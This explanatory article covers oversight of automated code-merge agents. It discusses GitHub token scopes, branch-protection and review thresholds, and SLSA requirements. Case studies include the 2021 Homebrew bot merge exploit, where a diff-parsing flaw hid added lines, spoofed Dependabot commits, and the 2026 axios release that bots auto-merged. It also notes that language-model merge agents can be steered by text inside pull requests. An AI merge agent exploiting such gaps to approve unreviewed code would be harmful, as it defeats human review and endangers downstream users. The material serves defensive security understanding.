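# Oversight of automated code-merge agents: permission scopes, human review thresholds and their failures

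## How a code change is merged, and who or what may merge it

An automated code-merge agent, or merge agent, is a program that approves or merges changes to a software project without a person performing that step. Some merge agents follow fixed rules, such as merging any update to an outside software package once the tests pass. Others use a language model to evaluate changes. Two controls limit merge agents. The permissions attached to an agent's credentials determine what it is technically able to do, and a review rule determines which changes a person must look at before they are merged. Both controls are mostly settings on the platform that hosts the code. GitHub is the largest of these platforms, and its terms are in common use.

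### One change, from branch to deployment

Suppose a developer at an online shop wants to fix a rounding error on the invoice page by changing two lines of code. The shop keeps its code in a repository, which stores the files and their revision history. Git, the version-control program that GitHub is built on, records each revision as a commit with its own identifier. The live shop runs whatever is on the main branch, so the developer creates a separate branch, a parallel line of development, and commits the fix there.

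She then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the commits on her branch into main. (GitLab calls this a merge request, and Meta's engineers call it a diff.) The pull request compares the old and new lines. Its latest commit is called the head commit, and each new commit she pushes to the branch becomes the new head. Earlier test results and approvals may therefore apply to an older version of the change than the one about to be merged.

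Opening the pull request starts the automated tests. On GitHub these usually run in GitHub Actions, a service that executes scripts called workflows, which are stored in the repository's `.github/workflows` directory. The shop has made the invoice tests a required check, so GitHub blocks the merge while they fail. It can still allow the merge if the tests were skipped, because according to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required check meets the condition if its status is successful, neutral or skipped.

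A colleague reads the two lines and submits an approving review. Main is a protected branch, which means GitHub blocks merges into it until certain conditions are met. The shop requires one approval and passing tests. The change now has both, so the developer presses the merge button. If she had turned on auto-merge earlier, GitHub would have merged the change as soon as the last condition was met. Another workflow then deploys the new version of main to the shop's servers. When deployment is automatic, as it is at many companies, the merge is the last point at which a person can stop a change before it reaches customers.

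A program can do any of the steps that a human does. A dependency bot such as Dependabot or Renovate opens pull requests that update the outside packages a project uses. An AI coding agent can write the fix, and another can review it. GitHub treats each of them, like the developer, as an identity with a credential.

### What a credential allows

An agent's permission scope is the set of actions its credentials technically allow. A program that calls GitHub presents a token, a string that works like a password, and how much the token allows depends a good deal on its type.

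Classic personal access tokens are the broadest. They act for the person who created them, reach every repository and organisation that person can reach, and may never expire (GitHub, 2022). A script that only labels bug reports can thus have access to all its owner's private code. In 2022 GitHub introduced a replacement, the fine-grained token, which works on selected repositories and has more than 50 separate permissions, each of which the owner sets to no access, read, or read and write. In the 2022 design these tokens also expired. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, the owners of an organisation can require their approval for any fine-grained token that accesses its resources. But the same document lists things that fine-grained tokens still cannot do, including working across several organisations at once and contributing to public repositories where the user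 is not a member. People who need those functions have a legitimate reason to keep a classic token.

A GitHub App has its own identity, separate from any person. An organisation installs the app on chosen repositories with chosen permissions. The app's actions appear under its own name, so they are easy to tell from a person's, and it keeps working after the employee who set it up leaves. Most commercial merge services run as GitHub Apps.

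Each job in a workflow receives a temporary token, the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, when it starts. The token covers only the repository that contains the workflow, and on GitHub's own machines it expires when the job finishes or after six hours, whichever comes first. This limits the damage if the token is stolen, but it doesn't restrict what the job does while it runs, and a job that tests a pull request may execute code nobody has read yet. For that reason, GitHub by default requires a person's approval before workflows run on changes written by its own AI agent, the Copilot coding agent. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets repository administrators skip that step, and warned that workflows may have access to tokens and secrets.

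The permissions that bear most on merging are these:

| Permission | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Contents, read | Download the code and its history |
| Contents, write | Push commits and merge |
| Pull requests, write | Open pull requests, comment on them, and submit reviews, including approvals |
| Workflows, write | Add or change the scripts in `.github/workflows` |
| Administration, write | Change repository settings, access and protection rules |

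To open a pull request through GitHub's programming interface, a fine-grained token needs write access to "Pull requests", according to GitHub's documentation. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews* lists the same requirement for submitting a review, which can be an approval, a request for changes or a comment. An organisation that wants a bot only to propose updates, or only to comment on other people's code, must therefore give it a permission that also covers approving.

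GitHub stops authors from approving their own pull requests. However, it checks only the account's identity, so two bots can approve each other's changes, and a person who can run a workflow can act under two identities. In January 2022, GitHub introduced a policy setting that controls whether GitHub Actions can approve pull requests. GitHub (2022) described the danger as a user having Actions supply the required approval for a change that no other user has reviewed. It let such approvals count by default to avoid breaking existing workflows. That May, GitHub (2022) extended the setting to cover opening pull requests. The January setting had not prevented users from having a workflow open a pull request with their code and then approving it themselves, since they were not formally its author.

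Merging a pull request requires broader permissions than approving one. In *PAT tokens unable to add to merge a PR*, GitHub user mhemmings reported that a fine-grained token could approve pull requests but could not enable auto-merge until it also had write access to contents, which the user thought "excessive to me for my use case". The requirement makes sense because a merge writes to the target branch, but it also allows a program that is only used for merging to push its own commits to any unprotected branch.

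According to GitHub's guidance for app developers, editing workflow files requires a separate permission. Anyone who can edit those files can alter the tests that are supposed to check the code, yet merge agents tend to get this permission. Aviator, which sells a merge queue, asks customers for write access to workflows because, according to its *GitHub App permissions*, its app may otherwise return an error on pull requests that touch them. The "Administration" permission is broader. It covers settings, access, rules, and the transfer or deletion of the repository, according to *Fine-grained repository permissions*, a third-party list of 36 repository permissions. An agent with this permission could change the rules that constrain it.

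### The settings that enforce review

A token with write access to contents can push straight to main unless branch protection blocks it. The most important part of that protection is the number of required approvals. GitHub counts approvals from reviewers who have write permission in the repository. Whether an approval by an AI agent also counts depends on further rules.

A repository can also have code owners, who are people or teams that must approve changes to the files listed under their names. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* notes that where a file has several owners, approval from any one of them is enough. If the shop lists both the payments team and a general maintenance group as owners of the invoice code, the maintenance group can approve a change to it without the payments team.

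Approvals raise the problem of the moving head commit. GitHub stores with each review the identifier of the commit under review, but an approval does not lapse just because the head has moved on. Say the colleague approves the two-line fix and the developer then pushes a third line. Without further settings, the third line goes in on the strength of an approval given before it existed. GitHub offers two remedies:

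- *Dismissal of stale approvals.* GitHub records the difference between the branch and main at the moment of approval. If that difference later changes, the approval disappears and someone has to approve again.
- *Approval of the most recent push.* Earlier approvals stay in place, but someone other than the person who pushed last must have approved the latest push. The colleague can satisfy this by approving a second time.

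GitHub presents the last-push condition as a compromise for long pull requests with many reviewers, and recommends dismissal to anyone worried about "hijacked" pull requests, where someone adds content after approval. The comparison between a branch and main starts from their latest common ancestor, the merge base. Under either setting, the approval also lapses if the merge base changes in a way that brings in new content.

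Like the ban on approving one's own pull request, the last-push condition compares identities and does not take into account who requested the change. If a developer asks an AI agent to write a fix and the agent pushes it under its own name, the developer counts as "someone other than" the pusher, so her approval meets the condition unless another rule excludes it. One person has then requested, approved and merged the change. This satisfies at most the formal requirements of separation of duties, the principle that whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it.

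Tools that sit on top of GitHub add a second layer of rules, which can differ from GitHub's own. Mergify, a service that merges pull requests when its own list of conditions holds, began automatically copying GitHub's last-push condition into that list only in June 2026, according to its announcement, *Merge protections honor GitHub's "require approval of most recent push"* (2026). The announcement describes approval by someone other than the author, whereas GitHub's rule requires approval by someone other than whoever pushed last. This may be loose wording, but when a bot opens a pull request and a person amends it, the author and the last pusher are different identities.

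GitHub's own enforcement has also had gaps. Until 2023, users could merge into a branch with required reviews even though no single pull request had the approval it needed, because GitHub combined approvals across pull requests. This exposed even teams that had configured everything correctly. GitHub closed the gap in 2023 (*Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests*).

Any person or integration with write permission can set the status of any required check, so a program can report that the invoice tests passed when they never ran. An administrator can prevent this by naming one GitHub App as the expected source, and GitHub then blocks the merge if the status comes from elsewhere. If the administrator chooses "any source" instead, people have to look up who set each status.

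Busy repositories often add a merge queue, because two changes can each pass their tests and still break main together, for instance when one renames a function that the other calls. The queue tests each change on top of the latest main plus the changes already waiting ahead of it, and merges it only if that combination passes. People have normally finished reviewing by then, so only the tests check the combined result.

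By default, GitHub's branch protection rules do not apply to repository administrators or to custom roles with permission to bypass them, though a separate setting extends the rules to both. In *GitHub Branch Protection Rules vs. Rulesets*, Kaschimer (2026) argues that most teams configured protection years ago and never revisited it, and that in small teams, where the administrator is also a developer, this exemption is enough to cause a production incident. He gives no count of such teams. The exemption matters for agents because a token that acts for an administrator may also be exempt. Rulesets, GitHub's newer alternative, have an explicit bypass list, which can include roles, teams and GitHub Apps. Anyone who can read the repository can view its rulesets, which makes them easier to audit.

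The UK Health Security Agency publishes a strict configuration that its developers must use. Its *Branch protection rules* makes almost everything described above compulsory: at least one approval, dismissal of stale approvals, approval of the last push, passing checks on an up-to-date branch, and no bypassing of pull requests. Review by code owners is optional.

### Kinds of review threshold

A review threshold is the rule that determines which changes a human must review before they merge. The simplest threshold requires human review of every change, which takes up a lot of reviewers' time when bots open dozens of pull requests. The alternatives all use some property of the change as a proxy for risk.

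Teams often use the *type of change* to decide whether a merge needs review. They may exempt corrections to documentation, or updates that raise a package from version 4.2.1 to 4.2.2, since by convention a change in the last number contains only bug fixes. However, the package's author chooses the version number, so an attacker who controls the package can label a malicious update as a bug fix.

A threshold by *file path* requires review when a change touches certain directories. A GitHub ruleset can name up to 15 teams, each with its own file patterns and a requirement of zero to ten approvals. If the requirement is zero, GitHub adds the team to the pull request for information but doesn't require its approval. An exclamation mark before a pattern exempts matching files, and later patterns override earlier ones. If the shop requires the payments team's approval for everything under `billing/`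 and someone later exempts `billing/templates/` to save time on layout changes, a change to a rounding formula inside a template no longer needs that approval.

An *author* threshold lets changes from a trusted bot skip a review that changes from a new contributor would need. This rule depends on the platform correctly identifying who wrote each commit, and a trusted bot's branch may contain commits from someone else. A *size* threshold exempts small changes on the theory that they can do less harm, though a two-line change can disable a password check.

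*Release age* applies to package updates. A cooldown is a minimum age that a release must reach before a bot may propose or merge it, in the hope that somebody else will discover a malicious release during the wait. A *risk score* reduces several such signals, or a language model's verdict, to one number, and a change that scores too high goes to a person. The team must choose the cut-off, and can only tell whether it chose well by tracking what happens to changes that score below it.

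None of the ruleset rules GitHub lists requires a reviewer based on lines changed, release age or a general risk score. Its rules on code-scanning alerts and test coverage do use thresholds, but they block the merge instead of requiring a reviewer. A team that wants one of the missing thresholds has to build it into a bot's configuration, or into a program that submits an approval or reports a required check. GitHub can then confirm that the approval or passing check exists, but not that the program behind it applied the threshold correctly.

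### Permission scope, task scope and erosion

Permission scope differs from task scope, which is what someone asked or authorised the agent to do. A dependency bot's task may be to merge minor package updates in one repository, but if it runs on a senior engineer's classic token, its permission scope is everything that engineer can reach. The difference goes unnoticed while the bot does only its task. It becomes apparent when the bot has a fault, an attacker takes over the token, or a language model acts on instructions hidden in the text it reads.

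Some gap between what a bot needs to do and what it is allowed to do is unavoidable because permissions are coarse. For example, a bot that may comment may also approve. The gap grows when someone adds the workflows permission because one merge failed with an error, or puts an app on the bypass list during an outage. Each change solves a real problem, but nobody has an urgent reason to reverse it afterwards.

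Erosion means that permission scope gradually stops matching task scope, or that a threshold stops working as intended, without anyone noticing. A threshold can erode even when no setting changes. For example, developers may move the payment code to a directory that the path rule does not cover, a required test may begin to skip itself, or reviewers who see forty harmless bot updates a week may approve the next one without reading it. The record gives little warning because a change that slipped through has the same green check and approval as one that somebody examined carefully.

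### What outside standards require

Companies that sell software services often have to show customers an audit report under SOC 2, a framework of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Its change management criterion, CC8.1, calls for companies to authorise, test, document and approve software changes before implementing them. It does not prescribe two-person review, and companies design their own controls. A company could in principle let a program approve low-risk changes, but it would have to persuade the auditor that this control is suitable and show that it worked as described.

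SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open specification for protecting software against tampering, is far more exact. Its current version, 1.2, released in November 2025, added the Source Track, a set of requirements for how source code is produced (SLSA, 2025). The track has four levels. Level 1 requires a version-control system, Level 2 a preserved history with evidence of who changed what, Level 3 technical controls that the platform enforces continuously, and Level 4 two-party review.

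At Level 4, SLSA's *Source* requires at least two trusted persons to agree to every change to a protected branch before it is merged. They can be the uploader and one reviewer, or two reviewers. They must agree to the final revision, so commits added during review need review too, and approval for one branch does not carry over to another. On GitHub, the final-revision rule requires something like dismissal of stale approvals, which a repository may well have switched off.

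The specification defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. On a plain reading, a pull request that an AI agent uploads under its own identity needs two human approvals to meet Level 4, because the agent is not a trusted person. If a developer uploads the agent's code from her own account, she counts as the uploader and needs only one colleague's approval, although the code and the amount of human attention may be the same.

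As an exception, an organisation may grant a "trusted robot" a standing exemption from a policy, including permission to merge changes without two-party review. The specification gives Dependabot as an example. A trusted robot must act in explicitly defined contexts, and no one may be able to influence its identity or codebase unilaterally. That condition suits a rule-based bot, whose behaviour follows largely from its code, better than a language model, whose behaviour an outsider can change with a sentence in a pull request, without touching its codebase. The definition does not mention such inputs.

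SLSA also requires an organisation that claims a control to show that the control has applied without interruption since a particular revision. If someone switches off required review for an afternoon and a change goes in, the record of continuous enforcement starts again from a new revision. The requirement catches disabled controls, but not those that are still switched on and no longer work, such as a required review in which the reviewer approves without reading.

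## Homebrew, 2021: a bot that approved simple package updates

Homebrew is a free package manager that downloads and installs programs on macOS and Linux. Until April 2021, a bot approved and merged some changes to Homebrew's package catalogue without a person reading them. The bot had no language model and checked each pull request against a fixed list of conditions, which makes it an early example of an automated review threshold. On 18 April 2021, a security researcher, with Homebrew's permission, got the bot to merge code that the conditions should have blocked.

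### What a cask contains

Homebrew divides its packages into formulae and casks. It builds most formulae from published source code on its own build system. A cask installs a ready-made application, often proprietary, which the user's computer downloads directly from the developer.

A cask is a short file. Homebrew's *Cask Cookbook* lists its fields, which include the application's version, the download address and a checksum (a fingerprint of the file the user should receive). When a developer releases a new version, somebody has to update the version and checksum in the cask, which usually means changing two lines.

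Casks are small programs written in Ruby, and in 2021 Homebrew ran them on users' computers. Anyone who could add a line to a cask could therefore run code on other people's machines.

### Why maintainers automated the approvals

The idea was several years old. In *Streamlining Updates*, adidalal (2015) set out a plan to reduce the work of keeping casks up to date, since contributors had to open a new pull request for each version of each application. Another maintainer, vitorgalvao, suggested letting a bot merge the simplest pull requests. The bot would accept a single commit to one existing cask if it changed only the version and checksums and passed all tests.

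Early in 2016 vitorgalvao withdrew the suggestion as "potentially dangerous". Homebrew allowed almost any text as a version, and some casks inserted the version into the download address. A malicious contributor could have chosen a "version" that sent the download to a different server. vitorgalvao argued that a human reviewer would notice such an odd version, and that simple updates did not take long to review.

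By 2021, Homebrew's cask repository was receiving about 74 new issues and pull requests a day. A version update merged on 11 November 2020 had the number 92428, and the researcher's pull request of 18 April 2021 had the number 104191. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in one series, so the number of pull requests alone was lower. If half of the items were simple updates and each took two minutes to review, reviewing them would have taken more than an hour a day in a project "run entirely by volunteers, not employees", as Homebrew describes itself. McQuaid, in *Robot Pedantry, Human Empathy*, recalls that in Homebrew's earlier days a maintainer had to copy each pull request onto their own installation and check that it worked.

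Slow review can also leave users exposed, because an update may fix a security hole. Homebrew now argues that, over its history, shipping urgent fixes quickly has protected far more users than were ever exposed to the credential-stealing attacks seen in other package managers. It gives no figures, but the point is reasonable. When a change really is just a new version and checksum, a program can check the format at least as reliably as a tired volunteer.

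### The test for skipping human review

Two GitHub Actions workflows handled simple package updates, according to Homebrew's *Security Incident Disclosure* (2021). `review-cask-pr` checked incoming pull requests and approved those that changed only a cask's version. That approval triggered `automerge`, which merged the change. The automation therefore had permission both to approve changes and to write them to the shared branch. Homebrew used this setup in its main cask repository and several related ones.

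RyotaK, the researcher who reported the flaw, described the most relevant conditions for approval:

- The pull request modifies exactly one file, which is in the directory for casks.
- It does not create, move or delete a file.
- It adds as many lines as it removes.
- Every added or removed line contains a version or a checksum.
- The new version has the same format as the old one, as when 2.3.4 replaces 1.2.3.

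The threshold combined the file path with the type of change. The author's identity did not protect the repository, since RyotaK was an outsider who submitted the change from a fork. The condition on the version's format largely answered the objection from 2016, because text that redirects a download does not look like an ordinary version number. RyotaK studied the conditions and could not find a way to get arbitrary code past them as written.

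None of them could establish that the application itself was safe. If an attacker had taken over a developer's download server, a pull request with the correct version and checksum of a malicious application could have passed. A human reviewer would probably have missed this too. Homebrew acknowledges in its current guide for cask maintainers that they cannot realistically reproduce proprietary applications to check them. The threshold could, if it worked, stop contributors from changing anything else in the cask.

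### How the program misread the change

`review-cask-pr` worked from a diff, a text that lists the added and removed lines, rather than from the files themselves. It fetched the diff from GitHub and passed it to an open-source library called git_diff. The library converted the text into a list of files and changed lines, and `review-cask-pr` applied its conditions to that list.

A flaw in the library could cause it to leave added lines off the list. An attacker could exploit this to keep code from being checked against the conditions. When GitHub merged a pull request, it merged the actual branch, including any lines the program had not checked.

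In RyotaK's demonstration, the library counted zero changed lines in the pull request. This met the conditions because the numbers of lines added and removed were equal, and there were no changed lines that contained anything other than versions and checksums. Requiring the version to change would have stopped this demonstration, though not necessarily every use of the flaw. A more general safeguard would have been to compare the library's line count with GitHub's count for each pull request, and to send the change to a person if the two differed.

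RyotaK began to suspect the library after finding a public report on its issue tracker that it miscounted changed lines. A wrong count is a minor fault in a tool that displays diffs, but at Homebrew it affected whether anyone would review the code.

The misreading led to a merge because the bot could approve the pull request, and no person had to review it between the approval and the merge. If the bot had only been able to label pull requests as simple updates, a maintainer who opened this one before merging it would have had a good chance of noticing the extra lines. Adding `automerge` was a separate step, but it did not check the content again, because it relied on the approval and the required checks.

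The case also suggests that fixed rules do not by themselves make a bot trustworthy. SLSA's condition for a "trusted robot" protects the bot's identity and codebase, but RyotaK changed neither. The content of a pull request was enough to make the rule-based bot approve a change its developers had meant to exclude.

### The demonstration and its effects

RyotaK found the flaw on 17 April 2021, Japanese time, and contacted a maintainer. Because Homebrew's disclosure programme required a demonstration, RyotaK asked the staff to add a test cask. They declined but suggested a harmless change to an existing cask. RyotaK chose the cask for iTerm2, a terminal application, and added code that printed a message.

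The first attempt failed because a required style check rejected the added code. RyotaK rewrote the code until it passed, and Homebrew's bot account, BrewTestBot, then merged the pull request. The style checker had examined the lines that git_diff left out, but it was designed to find badly written Ruby, so well-written malicious code could pass. The conditions that would have excluded those lines relied on git_diff.

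BrewTestBot merged the change at about 6 pm on 18 April. Homebrew reverted it within roughly an hour and completed its main fix by about 8 pm. A second fix followed on 19 April, which The Hacker News (2021) gives as the date of the repair. Homebrew disclosed the incident on 21 April.

RyotaK had assumed that the code would run only for people who installed iTerm2, but soon after the merge someone reported on Twitter that the message had appeared when they ran `brew cleanup`, which removes old files. Some Homebrew commands, including `brew cleanup` and `brew search`, executed every cask in the catalogue, even those for applications the user had not installed. A malicious version could therefore have run on the computer of anyone who received the updated catalogue and used one of these commands before the change was reverted.

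Homebrew reported that the demonstration had compromised a single cask with a harmless change and that users did not need to do anything. In its disclosure, Homebrew did not mention that the code had run for people who had not installed iTerm2, or say whether maintainers had searched earlier automatic merges for hidden lines. Neither Homebrew nor RyotaK reported any sign of a real attack, but an attack through the same flaw would have left the same record as a routine merge, with a bot's approval and passing checks.

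According to Homebrew (2022), the firm Radically Open Security began an outside security audit of Homebrew in October 2020 and delivered its final report on 31 March 2021, 18 days before the demonstration. The scope included ways to "deploy changes that haven't been reviewed", but the bot was still vulnerable to this when the audit ended.

### What Homebrew changed

Homebrew disabled `review-cask-pr` and removed it from all its repositories. It also replaced `automerge` with a built-in GitHub feature that had not existed when maintainers adopted `automerge`. Homebrew stopped bots from committing to the cask repositories and required a maintainer to manually review and approve every pull request there. Because this gave maintainers more work, Homebrew improved its documentation for new cask maintainers and began training maintainers from its formula repository to help.

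The ban on bot commits narrowed the bot's permission scope, and the requirement for manual approval replaced the automated threshold with the strictest one available. Either measure would have prevented the demonstration if the human reviewer had looked at the whole change.

The ban on bot commits did not last. In January 2024 BrewTestBot merged an update to the Loom app into Homebrew's cask repository, whose workflows again included an automatic merging action. Ecosyste.ms' *reitermarkus/automerge* describes that action as merging pull requests once they are approved and the required checks pass. A merge under a bot's name does not show who approved it, so these merges could still comply with the rule that a maintainer must review every cask change.

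For formulae, a maintainer now reviews and approves a pull request before BrewTestBot merges and publishes it. Homebrew's *BrewTestBot for Maintainers* warns that passing checks "are not a substitute" for reviewing the file. BrewTestBot also writes many of the updates. According to Homebrew's *Autobump*, an automated job checks for new versions of listed formulae and casks every three hours and opens pull requests for them. This saves contributors repetitive work while leaving maintainers to decide whether a change is safe.

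For casks, the instructions to human reviewers closely resemble the old bot's conditions. If the version and checksum both change and keep the same format, the guide's instruction is "Merge". How much safety human review adds therefore depends largely on whether the reviewer notices anything else in the diff. The guide requires more judgement when the checksum changes but the version does not. Maintainers must treat that as a possible attack on the vendor and normally wait for the vendor to confirm that the change was intentional.

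Other changes have limited the damage a bad merge can do. For default installations from its official repositories, Homebrew now sends users signed data instead of having their computers execute the cask files. But Trail of Bits' *Our audit of Homebrew* (2024) described remaining flaws in the automation that builds and publishes packages. These could have let an attacker secretly modify formula builds, and potentially take control of workflows and steal their secrets. The auditors did not consider the problems critical.

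Automatic approval has since returned, but only in the repository for the Homebrew program itself. Under Homebrew's guide, a bot can approve a lead maintainer's pull request there if nobody has reviewed it for at least 48 hours. The author must have approved someone else's pull request in that repository within the past week, all tests must pass, and GitHub's Copilot must have reviewed the change. The bot approves only on weekdays and does not approve drafts, changes to sensitive files or pull requests from forks.

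This threshold depends far more on who wrote the change than the 2021 threshold did, and an outsider like RyotaK could not get a change approved under it. It also leaves more time to catch a mistake, because most users run stable releases of Homebrew and a person still has to publish a new release before an automatically approved change reaches them.

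## Dependabot, Renovate and the axios release of March 2026

Homebrew's bot could check that a pull request changed only a version and a checksum, but not whether the new version was safe to install. Projects that automatically merge updates from a dependency bot have the same problem. On 31 March 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of axios, a JavaScript library for sending requests over the web. Axios has roughly 100 million downloads a week, according to United Nations University's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon*. Within minutes dependency bots were proposing the new version to other projects, and in some projects a bot also merged it.

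### From a new release to a pull request

A JavaScript project lists the packages it uses directly in `package.json`. Its lock file records the exact version of every installed package, including transitive dependencies, the packages that the listed ones need in turn. Most of these packages come from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. Dependabot, which is part of GitHub, and Renovate, which the company Mend maintains, read these files and check the registry for newer versions. When they find one, they edit the files on a new branch and open a pull request.

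Dependabot's version updates keep packages current. Its security updates respond to known vulnerabilities in GitHub's Advisory Database and raise a package only to the lowest version without the vulnerability. A security update also carries a compatibility score, the percentage of test runs that passed in other public repositories after the same update (Mohayeji, Agaronian and colleagues, *Investigating the Resolution of Vulnerable Dependencies with Dependabot Security Updates*). The score helps a maintainer guess whether the update will break something.

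By convention, a change in the first part of a package's version number (a major update) may break programs that use the package, a change in the second (minor) adds features, and a change in the third (patch) fixes bugs. Many teams therefore merge patch and minor updates automatically and leave major ones to a person.

The cut-off for automatic merging varies. One of GitHub's sample workflows merges only patch updates to a single named package. Nais' *Dependabot auto merge*, a guide for users of a Norwegian application platform, describes a workflow that merges everything except major updates, which it merges only for GitHub Actions. Actions are ready-made workflow components that often have access to a repository's tokens, so this rule is most lenient towards code that may have a lot of access.

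Maintainers have not always accepted the bots' proposals. Mohayeji and colleagues studied security updates that Dependabot opened in 978 actively maintained JavaScript projects between June 2019 and May 2020. Maintainers merged 2,391 (57%) of the 4,195 updates they had decided on, and another 221 were still open. These figures are old and predate version updates in GitHub's built-in Dependabot. An earlier study by Alfadel and colleagues found that most security pull requests from the bot's predecessor, Dependabot Preview, were merged within a day. But Dependabot Preview could merge its own pull requests, so a quick merge did not necessarily mean that a maintainer had acted quickly.

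### GitHub leaves auto-merge to its users

GitHub dropped that feature when it moved customers to the built-in Dependabot. GitHub's *Goodbye Dependabot Preview, hello Dependabot!* (2021) ruled out auto-merge "for the foreseeable future", saying that people should verify their dependencies before merging them. A blog post, *No Auto Merge* (2021), reproduces a reply from that January that gives a more specific reason. The unnamed respondent worried that auto-merge could "quickly propagate a malicious package across the ecosystem".

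The refusal had little practical effect. In the same announcement, GitHub advised users who had vetted their dependencies, or who used only internal ones, to install a third-party merge app or set up merging through GitHub Actions. GitHub's *Automate Dependabot with Actions* now provides sample workflows for approving and merging pull requests. Maintainers could also tell Dependabot to merge a particular pull request by commenting on it, until GitHub (2026) retired that command in January in favour of the platform's ordinary merge features.

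Many projects took up the suggestion. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked passwords and keys, reports that a simple GitHub search returns thousands of workflows that allow automatic merging for Dependabot.

### A merge workflow, line by line

A complete example comes from lethain, in *Automatically merging dependabot PRs*, who set up the mechanism for about a dozen repositories at work and demonstrates it on a personal blog. The workflow is short, and these are the lines that matter:

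1. `on: pull_request` starts the workflow when someone opens a pull request or pushes to it.
2. `contents: write` and `pull-requests: write` give the workflow's temporary token the permissions for merging and approving.
3. An `if` condition compares the account that opened the pull request with `dependabot[bot]`, and the repository's name with the blog's. If either does not match, GitHub skips the job.
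4. `dependabot/fetch-metadata@v2` works out which package the pull request updates and whether the update is major, minor or patch.
5. `gh pr review --approve` submits an approving review.
6. A second `if` condition restricts the final command to patch and minor updates.
7. `gh pr merge --auto --squash` turns on auto-merge, which will combine the commits into one and merge them.

Dependabot opens the pull request and GitHub Actions approves it, so GitHub's ban on approving one's own pull request does not apply. Neither tool has evaluated the new version of the package, so the approval shows only that the pull request came from the expected account.

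The workflow also runs the approval command before it checks the version number, so it approves major updates too. It doesn't merge them, but if the branch requires one approval and the repository counts approvals from Actions, the workflow's approval is enough. A maintainer can then merge a major update without another person's approval. The repository's owner may wrongly believe that major updates still get a full review. GitHub's sample for automatic approval has no condition on the version number either.

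With `--auto`, GitHub merges once the branch's requirements are met, so a failing test blocks the merge only if it is a required check. GitHub's guide therefore advises users to make their tests required. lethain had already seen one bad update merge because a test was missing, and considers this "valuable pressure to improve the testing quality". This is a fair argument for ordinary bugs, since a team can write the missing test after the first failure.

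Small differences in wording can change the threshold for human review. lethain's condition lists the update types it accepts, while the workflow at JHipster, a project that generates starter code for web applications, accepts every type except major. If the metadata step returned no type, lethain's workflow would leave the update for a person and JHipster's would merge it.

According to GitHub's guide, the temporary token cannot add a pull request to a merge queue, so the workflow must use a personal access token or a GitHub App's token instead. A team that adopts a merge queue to make merging safer may therefore give its merge agent a broader credential.

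### Commits that only appeared to come from Dependabot

Such a workflow depends on correctly recognising Dependabot. The action `github-action-merge-dependabot` approves and merges Dependabot's pull requests. NIST's *CVE-2022-29220 Detail*, a May 2022 entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that before version 3.2.0 the action checked whether the account behind the event (the actor) was `dependabot[bot]` but did not verify the cryptographic signature on the commits.

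Git lets people put any name and email address on a commit, and only a signature shows that the name is genuine. Another program in the same pipeline with sufficient permissions could therefore have added its own commit to a Dependabot pull request under Dependabot's name. The merge action would have accepted it, and maintainers probably could not have traced it. NIST's entry describes this as a theoretical risk and reports no attack.

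An older sample workflow from GitHub also checked the actor. The current samples check who opened the pull request, but someone else could still add a commit later.

In July 2023, attackers impersonated Dependabot. Checkmarx's *Surprise* describes malicious commits to hundreds of public and private repositories, most belonging to Indonesian accounts. The commits stole secrets from the repositories and passwords from visitors to the affected websites. Checkmarx, which sells security software, contacted some of the victims and found that the attackers had used stolen personal access tokens. GitHub's *Hardening repositories against credential theft* (2023) confirms that attackers with stolen tokens in some cases set the commit's username to `dependabot[bot]` to win users' trust.

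Accounts differ on whether anyone reviewed these commits. CNCF TAG Security's *Fake Dependabot commits*, an entry in a catalogue of supply-chain attacks, states that maintainers merged them, but also says that the attackers stole tokens to push directly. Checkmarx describes only the use of stolen tokens. If the attackers pushed directly, the false name made the commits look routine to anyone who saw them afterwards but did not help get the code in. The attack began on 8 July and Checkmarx noticed it on 24 July. Victims without an enterprise account had no log showing how their tokens had been used.

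In both cases, someone other than Dependabot wrote the code. The axios pull requests came from Dependabot and Renovate themselves, so even a perfect identity check would have let them through.

### The axios release, minute by minute

The lead maintainer of axios, jasonsaayman, described the attack in a post on GitHub. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces much of his account on a security mailing list. About two weeks before the release, attackers posing as the founder of a real company invited him to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a video meeting. During the meeting, a message said that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, which gave the attackers remote access to his computer and his npm account.

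The table below combines the maintainer's timeline with GitGuardian's observations of Dependabot and JHipster. The clock times in the JHipster rows are approximate because GitGuardian gives them as minutes after the release.

| Time on 31 March (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:21 | The attacker publishes axios 1.14.1 |
| about 00:25 | Dependabot pushes the first upgrade that GitGuardian observed in a public repository |
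| about 01:00 | The attacker publishes a second malicious version, 0.30.4; outsiders detect the attack and report it on GitHub, and the attacker deletes their reports |
| about 01:01 | Dependabot proposes 1.14.1 to JHipster |
| about 01:17 | JHipster's workflow merges it |
| 01:38 | An axios collaborator proposes marking the versions as deprecated, draws attention to the deleted reports and contacts npm |
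| 03:15 | npm removes both versions |

Version 1.14.1 was available for 2 hours and 54 minutes, and 0.30.4 for about 2 hours and 15 minutes. When JHipster merged the update, outsiders had known about the attack for about 15 minutes. But a maintainer who checked the axios repository then might have found no warnings, because the attacker controlled an account that could delete them. StepSecurity, a security company, reported the packages to npm as malware and opened an issue in the axios repository.

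The merge at JHipster came 16 minutes after the proposal. GitGuardian describes the result as malicious code in production, but the merge put the code in the project's main branch, and GitGuardian does not say whether JHipster published a release that contained it.

### What GitGuardian's numbers can support

GitGuardian found at least 895 public repositories that had upgraded axios to a malicious version. Only 527 were still available when it analysed them, so the more detailed figures leave out about two-fifths of the cases. The upgrade had gone directly to a branch in 313 of the available repositories and had come through a pull request in the other 214.

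Bots opened 154 of those 214 pull requests. GitGuardian attributes 111 to Dependabot and 30 to Renovate, but does not account for the other 13. It reports that 95 pull requests, or 60%, were merged into the main branch, 50 of them by a bot. That percentage is close to the share of the 154 bot pull requests (62%), not of all 214 (44%).

The choice of denominator makes a large difference to how common automatic merging appears:

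| Merges by a bot as a share of | Result |
|---|---|
| the 95 merged pull requests | 53% |
| the 154 pull requests that bots opened | 32% |
| the 527 repositories still available | 9% |
| all 895 repositories found | at least 6% |

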